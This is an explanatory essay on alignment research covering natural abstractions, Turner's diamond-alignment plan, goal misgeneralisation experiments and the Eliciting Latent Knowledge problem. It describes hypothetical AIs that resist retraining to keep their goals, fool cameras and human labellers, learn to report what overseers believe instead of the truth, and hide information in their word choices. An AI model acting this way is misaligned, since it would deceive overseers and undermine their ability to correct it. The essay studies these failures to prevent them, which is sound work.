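The coin example also illustrates an unsolved technical problem. If Λ is the exact bias, you can't recover it from either half, because one half may give an estimate of 0.72 and the other 0.68. Rounding the bias to 0.7 makes it easier to recover, but then the first half still tells you a little about the second, even once you know the rounded value. Earlier versions of the theory avoided this problem by allowing some randomness in the latent, but their guarantees about translation were weaker. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that whenever a latent of this looser kind exists, a strict one does too, but they found a fatal flaw in the proof and withdrew it. Wentworth also warned that anyone who applies the theory directly to today's language models is probably very confused.

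### Critics of the hypothesis

Soares liked the aim of the research but was disappointed by Wentworth's mathematics at the time, which came before natural latents. He found that one central theorem applied only to an infinite number of variables and that its conclusion didn't carry over to large finite numbers, so it had no consequences for windows, of which there are finitely many. Natural latents fix this because they work with as few as two variables and come with error bounds.

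Soares's other complaint was that Wentworth's theorems assumed a small summary existed, such as the average energy of a gas, without explaining why the world so often allows one. This complaint still applies to the 2025 theorem, which describes what follows if a natural latent exists but doesn't establish whether "window", "harm" or "honesty" corresponds to one. Soares guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a very large number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which it used.

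Jenner, Lang and Chan, in *Natural Abstractions*, separated two claims that often appear together. One is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The other, which they call the Redundant Information Hypothesis, is that a particular kind of mathematics describes those abstractions. The first could be true even if the second is false. They wrote out full proofs of several of Wentworth's results, and criticised the research for its methods, slow progress and unclear relevance to alignment. They also found that several key claims had no theoretical support. Wentworth largely accepted this, and conceded that he had been too quick to assume, from experience with physics, that the information distant things share would always fit into a few variables.

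*Abstractions are not Natural* makes the more radical criticism that when two systems share concepts, it is almost always because the systems are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and someone from an isolated island won't have the concept "laptop". Goals matter too. The post illustrates this with a game in which players can turn each pixel in a 6 × 6 grid black or white. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, while the other scores for black pixels in the central square and white ones around the rim. If both need short programs, the first will form the concept "top half" and the second "central square". A player with unlimited memory could list what to do at each of the 36 pixels and have neither concept. If the hypothesis covers only systems with similar senses, environments, limits and goals,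 it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

Wentworth accepted only part of this. He agreed that the environments have to be similar. He thinks different senses slow convergence but don't prevent it, since humans can't see infrared or radio waves but acquired both concepts as their science improved. He also thinks capable systems should converge despite different goals and limits, and that a failure to do so would refute the hypothesis. But the systems have to be good at a wide range of tasks, which a player of the pixel game isn't. Another commenter suggested putting both players on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, and would need the other's concepts to do it.

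This defence is reasonable, and it makes the hypothesis more than trivial. But it also makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a defender can say that any current AI with strange concepts isn't capable or general enough. The most testable part may be Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set. If he's right, weaker systems might use different concepts from the set, but researchers shouldn't find a continuous range of concepts.

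### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Yudkowsky replied to Wentworth's post with a milder position than Lethality 33 suggests. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects human and AI concepts to overlap when they serve purely to predict the natural world. He expects less overlap on concepts about what one can do with things, and much less on what he calls *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals.

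One of his examples is "easy to understand". A proof or a poem is easy only relative to the effort a person needs to understand it, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. Other commenters suggested "appealing" as another reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as ones that aren't reflective. Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility and human values are heavily reflective. Happiness and pain are states of our own minds, and most of us want some control over our own future. By contrast, a robot that only wants less blue in the universe has a goal that hardly refers to the robot.

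If he is right, overlap on electrons and temperature is weak evidence about the concepts that matter most for safety. The examples in the theory of natural latents are mostly coins, gases and dogs, so they don't show whether he is right. An AI's concept of kindness is much harder to keep stable than its concept of diamond. A former MIRI researcher recalled that Yudkowsky used to be fairly optimistic about diamond, because carbon atoms would remain a useful idea however much the AI learned.

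One objection is that human minds are part of the environment too. An AI that has to predict people may need to know what they find easy, even if it never finds anything easy itself, and perhaps also what they value. Wentworth tentatively took up this point a year and a half later. He thought "easy for a human to understand" might well be a natural concept for any mind that models humans, but he didn't expect an AI to use it to steer its own thinking, as people do. Similarly, a doctor can have a very accurate concept of a patient's pain without that concept affecting the doctor the way pain affects the patient.

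Yudkowsky also doubts that current training methods could make an AI pursue human values, even if those values have a fairly short translation into the AI's concepts. He suspected that most of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this. Wentworth replied that he doesn't trust training to do it either. His plan, which he outlines again in *The Plan* (2025), is to learn enough about abstraction to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, find one that would make a good target, and redirect the AI's search for plans towards it. Natural abstractions would make it possible to read the concepts, but redirecting the search is a separate problem.

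The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how human-like an AI's motivations have to be. If people meant to give an AI unlimited power over the future, they would want it to share their values very closely. Carlsmith thinks safety requires less than this. A safe AI has to behave acceptably in the situations it faces, and above all not try to take control when it gets the chance. An AI with a strange version of "honest" or "obedient" could do this if its version agreed with ours often enough in those situations.

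The image classifiers give this some support, since they sort ordinary photographs very well, partly by using patterns that nobody can see. But they failed when someone searched for images on which those patterns and the human concept disagree. An AI that compares a huge number of plans and picks the one that best fits its own concept of "acceptable" might carry out the same kind of search without anyone intending it. A slightly alien concept is therefore much less dangerous in an AI that uses it to rule out a few kinds of action than in one that tries to satisfy it as fully as possible.

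## An agent rewarded for reaching diamonds

An AI's concept of diamond affects its behaviour only if training connects the concept to the AI's decisions. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner described how fairly ordinary training methods might make this connection. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values. The AI in his story kills everyone, but he still counts the story as a success because the AI makes lots of diamonds, rather than something else that accompanied diamonds in training.

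Nobody has tried the whole plan, but experiments on small game-playing agents bear on parts of it.

### Turner's plan

The plan relies on *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries things, gets a numerical reward for some of them, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. It has five stages:

1. *Pretraining.* A large network learns to predict text, images and other data, with more diamonds in them than usual. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, it forms the concept "diamond" along the way.
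2. *Imitation.* The network learns to control a robot by copying people in a simulation. Some of these people walk towards diamonds because they want them.
3. *Reward.* The robot gets a reward for approaching diamonds. The trainers also show it sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects, and penalise it for approaching those.
4. *Harder tasks.* The robot has to win chess games and solve mazes, with a diamond waiting at the end of each task.
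5. *Self-protection.* The AI comes to understand its own training. It realises that further training could make it care less about diamonds, which would lead to fewer diamonds, so it prevents this.

Turner describes the AI's motives as *shards*. A shard is an influence on decisions that switches on in certain situations, such as a wish for pretzels that someone has only when a bag is nearby. The diamond shard starts as little more than "if a diamond is nearby, approach it", and later guides long plans. To make it more ambitious, the trainers offer the AI a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and reward it for taking the gamble. Turner expects other shards to form, for power, games and human approval. He needs the diamond shard to be strong, but it doesn't have to be the only one.

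### Reusing a concept

The simplicity argument comes in at the third stage. Turner thinks that once a network has the concept "diamond", changing the network so that it moves towards diamonds is "relatively direct". Training would have to do more work to build a new concept and connect it to the robot's movements.

The relevant description length is that of the goal *given* the pretrained network, K(goal | network), which can be far smaller than K(goal). If the network has about a million concepts, 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of them, since 2²⁰ is about a million, however long the concept's definition would be from scratch. Pretraining has already supplied that definition, which removes much of the difficulty in the quantum-field example, where "philosopher" took vastly more bits than a place and time.

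But "gem", "shiny object" and "object" also take 20 bits each. Reuse gives us a reason to expect the agent's goal to involve some ready-made concept, but not "diamond" in particular, which is why the trainers need the sapphires and chairs. Turner also suggests looking inside the network to see which features a diamond activates, then choosing training scenes in which only the diamond feature separates the rewarded cases from the others. He wants to do this early, before the AI knows it is in training and could behave well just to keep its existing goals.

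Turner's claim is about how easily small weight changes can produce the behaviour, and bits are only a stand-in for that. He cites theoretical work on which behaviours a network learns fastest, and takes it to show that networks learn a new behaviour more quickly when it resembles something they can already do.

### Diamonds or what people label as diamonds

One commenter thought most of the plan was basically right, but saw a fatal flaw in the labels. People make mistakes about which objects are diamonds. If they reward the AI by their own judgement, the goal of reaching whatever they judge to be a diamond will earn more reward than the goal of reaching actual diamonds, so training will strengthen the first goal more.

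Turner replied that the network already has the concept "diamond" at this stage but has never received labels for its behaviour, so it should connect its decisions to that concept. The commenter answered that the network doesn't have a ready-made *goal* in either case. "Producing diamonds" is a different concept from "diamond", and "approaching diamonds" also requires a concept of whatever is approaching them. Training has to put the goal together from parts, like a sentence in the network's internal language, and the length of that sentence relative to its rivals is what matters.

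Invented figures can show how the comparison works. Suppose each word of the internal language is 20 bits long. "Produce diamonds" takes two words, or 40 bits. "Produce whatever the labeller takes for a diamond" might take five, or 100 bits. If the labels are perfect, both goals fit them equally well, and the first is 2⁶⁰ times as likely under the simplicity prior.

Now suppose the agent has made 1,000 objects, and the labeller mistakes every cubic zirconia, a cheap imitation, for a diamond. The goal "produce diamonds" matches these labels only with a list of exceptions. There are about 8 × 10¹² ways to choose 5 objects out of 1,000, so a list of 5 exceptions takes about 43 bits, and a list of 10 takes about 78. A third goal, "produce diamonds or zirconia", takes four words and needs no list.

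| Goal | No zirconia | 5 zirconias | 10 zirconias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce diamonds | 40 bits | 83 bits | 118 bits |
| Produce diamonds or zirconia | 80 bits | 80 bits | 80 bits |
| Produce whatever the labeller takes for a diamond | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |

Five mistakes in a thousand are enough for the zirconia goal to narrowly beat the intended one, and with ten, the labeller goal beats it too. If the labeller also mistakes a second kind of stone for diamond, a goal that names diamonds and both imitations takes six words, or 120 bits, and the labeller goal becomes the shortest of all once there are enough examples of both mistakes. Random mistakes do less harm because none of the goals can predict them. All three goals need the same extra list, so "produce diamonds" keeps its lead.

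Quintin Pope, who had given Turner feedback on the post, argued that learners rarely work out the distant causes of their rewards. People don't discover their brain's reward circuitry by noticing what they enjoy, and hardly anyone makes it their goal to stimulate it. As the table suggests, this is only a partial answer, because the agent can learn that zirconia counts without understanding the labeller. The commenter made the same point about any mistake with a simple pattern. A model trained on human writing may also have a short expression for "what people call a diamond", in which case the labeller goal would be hardly more complex than the intended one from the start.

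In the table, training is a search for the shortest total description, but Turner doesn't think it works like that. He expects a few mistaken rewards to produce a weak extra shard alongside a strong diamond shard. The commenter expected training to favour the better-fitting shard exponentially, much as each bit saved doubles a hypothesis's weight. They also disagreed about whether a mixture would help. An agent that wants diamonds and zirconia might make some of each, or only zirconia because that takes fewer resources.

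Nate Soares, who has also argued that niceness is unnatural for an AI to learn, replied to Turner separately. He expected the agent to learn goals about glittering things, stones with a stylish cut, or being *near* diamonds. He also thought a robot trained only to find diamonds would never learn to think, while tasks that require thinking would reward other goals, such as understanding the world. Turner called the first problem one of his main worries, but asked why the agent would have those goals instead of the diamond goal rather than alongside it. He didn't object to an AI also liking to understand the world.

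### What a smarter agent does with its goal

Even if training installs exactly the right goal, the agent may do something strange with it later. This problem is about how an agent with several goals changes once it can think about them, and knowing the length of "produce diamonds" in the network's language doesn't help much with that.

Turner argues that the agent will protect its diamond goal because any plan that weakens the goal leads to fewer diamonds. It could test each update on a copy of itself, return to an earlier version if something went wrong, or quietly set its learning rate to zero. Soares objects that reflection can settle conflicts between goals in unpredictable ways. For example, someone may greatly enjoy mocking outsiders but feel slightly uneasy about it, and we can't tell from the strength of these feelings which one will survive reflection. He sees no reason why the diamond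 goal in particular should survive.

Turner agreed that the process is sensitive and needs much more thought, perhaps a mathematical theory of how coalitions of values behave. But he thought Soares's example was a special case, because mockery directly conflicts with kindness. The goals of making diamonds and making staples compete only for materials, so an agent with both could use one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples. Another reader was less optimistic, and suggested that the part of the agent that reflects will favour its own goals. It may plan around the pull towards diamonds, as a person on a diet plans around a craving for ice cream.

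One of Turner's open questions is what happens to the concept when the agent's picture of the world changes. For an AI that thinks it is a robot, being near a diamond has a clear meaning. If it then discovers that it is a program running on thousands of servers, it isn't obvious what "near" should mean.

A powerful agent might also search for the plan that its diamond concept rates most highly, and find one that fools the concept, as altered photographs fool image classifiers. Turner thinks an agent that understands itself will avoid this. A person who values time with friends wouldn't choose a plan that makes them falsely believe they are with friends, because they can foresee that no friends would be there. A commenter asked how searching for a plan that fools you differs from considering a very large number of plans and choosing the one that seems best. Turner was confident that they differ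 but didn't yet have a full account of why. That confidence is not very reassuring, because the plans that matter most are the ones whose flaws the agent can't see in advance.

Turner and Soares disagree partly about what the problem was. MIRI researchers had originally asked how to build an AI that definitely maximises one simple quantity, because we would learn from the solution how to aim a mind at a target. Soares said that Turner hadn't solved this, but Turner had never claimed to. Turner says at the start of his post that making a lot of diamonds is enough, and in December 2022 he added a note that a pure diamond maximiser seemed to him extremely hard to build and "anti-natural". He was willing to accept an AI with mixed goals even when human values are at stake, and said he would much rather have a guaranteed tenth of the reachable universe than a 20% chance of all of it.

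### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on which goal an agent learns use CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example.

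An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so the success rate alone is hard to interpret. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random between moving right, up-right and down-right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

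The agent could also have learned to reach the wall instead of running right, because the coin was always next to a wall in the training levels. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. But the agent also had a critic, a component that estimated future reward, and its estimates were highest just in front of the wall. They didn't clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The same rewards had therefore taught two parts of the agent different goals, running right and reaching the wall.

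None of these goals is exotic. "Right", "wall" and "coin" are all short and familiar, so we can't predict which one the agent will learn from the claim that training favours natural concepts. CoinRun also doesn't directly test Turner's plan, because the agents had no pretraining and so no concept of a coin to reuse.

But a pretrained concept might not have been enough. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found parts of a network, trained to find cheese in mazes, that tracked the cheese's position. The researchers replaced the activity of these parts with activity recorded when the cheese was at the bottom right. In most cases, the network then headed for the top right, where the cheese had been in training. The network represented the cheese's position but didn't consistently use it to choose where to go.

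### How much varied training it takes

Moving the coin in only 2% of the training levels (about 2,000) prevented most of the misgeneralisation that Langosco and colleagues had seen. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Their agent then went for coins anywhere, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one. Because running right no longer reliably earned the reward, the agent learned something much closer to the intended goal.

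Two per cent isn't a general rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of levels that separated the intended goal from a substitute in three small maze games. In one game, 1% was enough for ordinary training to teach the agent the intended goal. In the other two, it took about 10%.

They also proved why a small share may not be enough. Scale the rewards so that the most an agent can lose on any level is 1, and let α be the share of levels on which the two goals differ. An agent that pursues the substitute loses nothing on the other levels, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops when the agent is within ε of the best possible average, it can accept the substitute whenever

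α ≤ ε

Their remedy is to train against an adversary that looks for levels where the agent has high *regret*, meaning a large gap between its reward and the best possible one. If an agent's regret is at most ε on every level, it loses at most ε on average over any mixture of levels, however rare those levels were in training. In practice, the best version worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000. But it relied on knowing the highest possible reward for each level. When it had to estimate this in a game about collecting keys and opening chests, it did worse than ordinary training.

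The method also needs a correct reward on the unusual levels. A computer can easily tell whether a mouse has reached the cheese. For diamonds, the adversary would look for objects that the agent and the labeller classify differently. If the labeller is wrong about zirconia, the training would teach the agent the same mistake.

A person can sometimes identify the intended goal with very little information. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's software to compare the training levels with 50 new ones, without any new rewards. The software produced two possible goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person only had to choose between them, which takes one bit of information. The retrained agent then got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. This method works when the intended goal is on a short list and a person can recognise it from pictures.

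### Goals that an agent learned earlier

Turner's fourth stage depends on *gradient starvation*. Once the diamond concept reliably earns the reward, little error remains to correct, so training does little to connect the agent's decisions to a different concept, even one that predicts the world much better. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as red crosses or black rings, then trained most of them again with another object. Afterwards, they had each agent choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs.

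The agents' preferences were surprisingly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Features from the first round kept their value after the second. If the objects from the two rounds shared a feature, such as colour, that feature became more valuable, and the new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have.

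Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the value of the rewarded object until it reaches a target, then stops. Suppose that the target is 8 points and that colour and shape are equally easy to learn:

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Red ring only | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the second row, "red" already supplies 4 of the 8 points when the second round begins, so only 4 are left for training to add, and "red" takes half of those. If we then offered this agent a blue cross and a blue ring, it would prefer the cross, although its latest rewards were all for rings. (In the real agents, shape counted for more than colour. Langosco's team had found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.)

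This supports Turner's view that early goals can survive later training. But the effect would protect "shiny object" just as well as "diamond", so the trainers would have to get the first goal right. The order of training also mattered less than the individual cases suggest. A version of the model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well, at 87.1% compared with 87.7%, while one that ignored the first round reached only 77.3%. Each agent was a small network that the researchers trained once. A commenter on Turner's post suspected that early training has less influence on very large networks, and doubted that the quirks of gradient descent would happen to be exactly what alignment needed.

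Pretraining may also give an agent concepts that already influence its decisions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model on simple grid mazes. In one maze, the agent picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. When it could choose between two paths, only one of which had a useless key on it, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, pretraining had already inclined the agent to pick up keys before anyone rewarded it for doing so.

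## A model trained to answer questions about what it knows

The diamond plan went wrong when the labeller mistook zirconia for diamond. A capable AI might be able to tell the two apart even when the labeller can't, and people would then want to ask it which is which. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI to answer questions by reporting what it knows. Researchers usually call this problem ELK.

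A mechanism that reports what the AI knows and one that reports what a person would believe could do equally well in training. Both are easy to understand, so neither is exotic in the way the quantum-field model is. But a preference for short mechanisms can still select the wrong one.

### The vault

The standard example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for people to operate. The AI's main part is a *predictor*, a network that takes the first part of a camera recording and a plan of action, and predicts the rest of the recording. The AI searches through many plans, people judge the predicted recordings, and the AI carries out the plan whose recording looks best to them.

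A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera will look excellent, even if a thief steals the diamond. More cameras would help up to a point, but the search could find a plan that fools all of them. Still, the predictor must have represented the trick somehow, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

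People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as plans from a weak AI whose tricks are obvious. They have to hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when nobody can follow the plan.

### Two reporters that agree in training

To make the problem precise, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with *Bayes nets*, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. A person's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point.

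The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It looks for the point where the diamond is and checks whether that point lies inside the vault. The *human simulator* ignores most of the predictor. It takes the predicted recording and the plan, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If z is the predictor's internal state, v the predicted recording and a the plan, the two reporters are

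translator: answer = T(z)

simulator: answer = B(v, a)

where T is the translation and B gives the viewer's beliefs. The viewer is right about every training case, so the two answers are always the same in training. When a picture covers the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

A "human simulator" is a reporter that works out the answers for itself instead of looking them up in the predictor. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a post about common misunderstandings of the problem, argues that such a reporter doesn't need to want to please anyone, although its name suggests a flatterer. A reporter could also work out the answers using concepts quite unlike a person's. There are therefore many alternatives to the translator, and none of them would have learned in training how to answer questions that are too hard for people.

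Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into theorems. They call an answer y *honest* if no other answer is more probable in the AI's own model, given what it observes:

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every y′

A *truthful* answer is one that is correct. An AI's honest answers are truthful if it has enough information and is capable enough, but even then, rewarding correct answers may not train it to be honest. Suppose an engineer labels computer code as correct or faulty, and makes no mistakes in training but would miss some subtler faults elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training doesn't favor any one of several equally capable AIs, it may produce one that gives the engineer's answers instead of honest ones. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and they follow a learnable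 pattern, every AI that does as well as possible gives the engineer's answers.

The result about the perfect engineer shows only that a bad outcome is possible. A bias towards simplicity is one way training could favor one outcome over the other. It might rule out the simulator or the translator.

### Which reporter is shorter

The translator seems shorter at first. The simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world, including how every concept depends on the others, and a procedure for reasoning with it. The translator is more like a dictionary, with one entry per concept. It can leave out how the concepts are related because the predictor has already done the reasoning.

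However, the length of a dictionary entry depends on the predictor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person's model has 1,000 concepts, that it takes 500 bits to describe how each one depends on the others, and that the reasoning procedure takes another 100,000 bits. The simulator then needs 600,000 bits, whatever the predictor is like. (As always, these lengths depend on the language, here that of the network.)

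| Predictor's concepts | Bits per entry | Translator, all 1,000 concepts | Translator, 5 concepts | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the person's | 20 | 20,000 | 100 | 600,000 |
| Solid objects and their parts | 300 | 300,000 | 1,500 | 600,000 |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Something much stranger | 200,000 | 200,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |

The translator is shorter than the simulator if the predictor represents the world as objects. If the predictor represents the world as molecules, the simulator is shorter, and a simplicity prior would overwhelmingly favour it.

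Christiano and colleagues suggest training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The column for five concepts shows how this might help. The translator needs only a few entries, while the simulator still needs nearly the whole model of the world to predict what a viewer would conclude. With these figures, the translator is shorter unless an entry takes more than 120,000 bits. That is a large improvement, but the translator could still be longer, because nobody knows how long an entry can get.

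Christiano and colleagues use molecules only as an illustration. They don't think an AI is very likely to reason from low-level physics, and they note that the physical world has only finite complexity. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which parts of the AI's reasoning don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the predictor turns out. They look for one by playing a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a possible world where that method produces a bad reporter. The breaker doesn't have to show that this world is likely, but the failure must be clear-cut, meaning that the AI understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and is predicting the effects of the event it denies.

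Christiano and colleagues aim for the worst case because a method that works for human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, before anyone can develop a new one. This standard is stricter than most defenders of the simplicity argument accept. A win for the breaker is also weak evidence of how often a method would fail. They find it plausible that ordinary training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

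The builder might start by improving the labels. One person could operate the vault, try to fool another who watches the recording, and then label the case correctly. If the software has a hundred exploitable flaws and the watcher thinks of only three, a reporter that imitates the watcher will get some of these labels wrong. The breaker replies with a simulator that checks all hundred. It still uses a human model of the world, though more thoroughly, so it will miss an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

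The builder could then have AI assistants teach people more physics. But explaining a fact to people may take far more computation than training a network that uses it, so people may never catch up with the predictor. In the extreme case, people could replace their own model with the one that predicts best. The breaker answers that the best model may not contain "diamond" at all, in which case people couldn't use it to label anything.

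### Penalties for computation and for versatility

Since better labels can't guarantee an honest reporter, the builder needs to change which reporter training selects when several give the same answers. A penalty on length fails if the dictionary is long enough. A penalty on computation looks better at first, because the simulator has to reason through a person's whole model to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning.

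The breaker replies that the training questions may not be hard enough for this to matter. If fairly quick reasoning in the person's model answers them all correctly, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, while a translator for a predictor with 10¹³ variables may have to look at a great many of them. Some problems, such as recovering the text of an encrypted message, are extremely hard, but probably neither reporter could solve them. Christiano and colleagues still found this penalty more promising than the ideas they had considered earlier, because someone might find a set of questions on which the translator saves enough computation for training to favor it.

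They also considered penalising a reporter for using results from late in the predictor's calculation. The predictor first works out that the thief takes the diamond and then works out what the camera shows, so the translator can answer earlier than a reporter that predicts the viewer's belief. But a thief might first hack the camera, and then steal the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the hack has succeeded, the viewer will certainly believe that the diamond is safe, whether or not the thief then takes it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict this belief will answer before the translator does.

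Another difference is that a dictionary works for only one language. If someone rearranged the predictor's variables, the translator would produce nonsense, but the simulator would work with any predictor that represents the recording in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a penalty of roughly

log(number of predictors the reporter works with)

They justify this by counting the predictor and the reporter together. Someone who already knows how people see the world can learn a lot about the predictor from a dictionary between its concepts and ours, so the same bits can do "double duty" by helping to describe both the predictor and the reporter. Suppose the predictor takes 5,000,000 bits to describe and represents the world in terms of molecules. The predictor and the translator take 7,000,000 bits if described separately, while the predictor and the simulator take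 5,600,000. If the dictionary makes 1,500,000 bits of the predictor's description unnecessary, the total with the translator falls to 5,500,000, which is 100,000 less than the total with the simulator.

The breaker looks for a predictor with a great many variables but a short description, such as one that applies the same few physical laws to every atom. Suppose its description takes 1,000,000 bits. A simulator can store a copy of that description and give nonsense answers whenever the predictor doesn't match it. The simulator then works with only one predictor, so it avoids the penalty. With the copy it takes 1,600,000 bits, which is still less than the translator's 2,000,000. For the 5,000,000-bit predictor, the copy alone would have been longer than the translator.

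### Scrambled simulators and misused helpers

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and Xu worked, offered prizes for new ideas. ARC's *ELK prize results* sorts most of the 197 proposals into families, each with its own counterexample.

Several people proposed looking for the simulator directly. A simulator contains a model of a human, so it should be easy to adapt into a system that predicts other human behaviour. They suggested penalising a reporter during training if a second AI can make such predictions from the reporter's internal activity.

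The counterexample is an *obfuscated* simulator. Programmers can scramble a program so that it still runs correctly but nobody can read it or reuse its parts, and many cryptographers think that very strong scrambling is possible. A scrambled simulator would give the same answers and pass the test. If scrambling adds 50,000 bits, the total is 650,000 bits, still far fewer than the translator for molecules needs. This reporter really is exotic. Ordinary training would do little to favor it, but a penalty on readable simulators would favor it.

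Another family of proposals makes the predictor depend on the reporter. In one version, the predictor works for a while and then uses the reporter to describe the situation in human terms. A helper AI uses the human model to reason about that description and passes its conclusions back. An honest description could save the predictor a lot of work, but a simulator's description saves it nothing, because the predictor already had to do the helper's work to produce it.

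But honesty may not be the best way to use the helper. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a long calculation. The reporter could describe an imaginary room where a computer runs that calculation and its output decides what happens next. The helper would then do the calculation to predict what happens in the room. The predictor would get useful work done through a description that has almost nothing to do with the vault.

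A similar proposal rewards the reporter if its answers help another AI with a task. The reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that blocked the simpler ways of hiding information, although it could still imagine worlds in which those proposals fail.

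Some people suggested training the reporter on judgements from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to a perfect one. It might instead learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat better than any in the series, who can still be fooled. Labelling each judgement with its evaluator's level helps, but the label "perfect" never occurs in training, so the reporter's response to it could be almost anything. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a version of this idea to language models. It gives the model judgements of varying quality during training, along with information about their quality, and then asks for an ideal evaluator's judgements.

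### Is translation cheap once the predictor exists?

In these counterexamples, the translator is usually long because the predictor's concepts are so different from ours. One reply is that training has already produced the predictor, so the relevant length is K(reporter | predictor), the length of the reporter *given* the predictor. An agent's goal can likewise be short given the concepts the agent already has. If the predictor uses the diamond's position to make its predictions, its calculations must contain that position somewhere. The translator only has to find it and convert it, which shouldn't take many more bits than the part of the predictor that tracks the diamond.

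This limits the translator's length relative to the predictor, but not relative to the simulator. A translator that is always 0.1% as long as its predictor exceeds 600,000 bits once the predictor exceeds 600 million bits, which is only 75 megabytes.

The simulator's length may not stay fixed either. After the builder's improvements, it has to imitate people with powerful AI assistants, and the Alignment Research Center accepts that such a simulator might be too slow or complex to compete, though nobody has shown that it would be. But the simulator can also reuse parts of the predictor. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour probably contains a model of what people think, and *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* mentions that this model may be easier to extract than the true state of the world. Both reporters would then be short, and the large numbers in the table would no longer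 matter.

Another version of the reply relies on gradual training. A simple predictor needs only a short dictionary, so the first reporter is likely to be honest. As the predictor grows, adding a little to the dictionary may always take fewer bits than switching to a simulator. Many machine learning researchers are optimistic for reasons like this.

The breaker needs a predictor that changes abruptly. In the Game of Life, cells in a grid switch on and off by simple rules, and some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. A predictor could track every cell, or it could track gliders. If a predictor that has always tracked cells begins to track gliders as well, the translator suddenly needs a second set of translation rules, and adding a simulator for the new method may take fewer bits than adding those rules. The reporter would then answer honestly about some things and not others,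 depending on how the predictor represents them.

### Truth probes in language models

Language models are predictors too, and because they learn from human writing, they are likely to represent both what is true and what people believe. Researchers have tried to read out what is true with linear probes, the weighted sums that others used to find the board in OthelloGPT. A probe is about the shortest possible reporter. Its few thousand weights are too few to model a human viewer, so it can act as a simulator only if the language model already computes what people would believe. All probes on the same layer are also equally long, so we can't use description length to choose between them.

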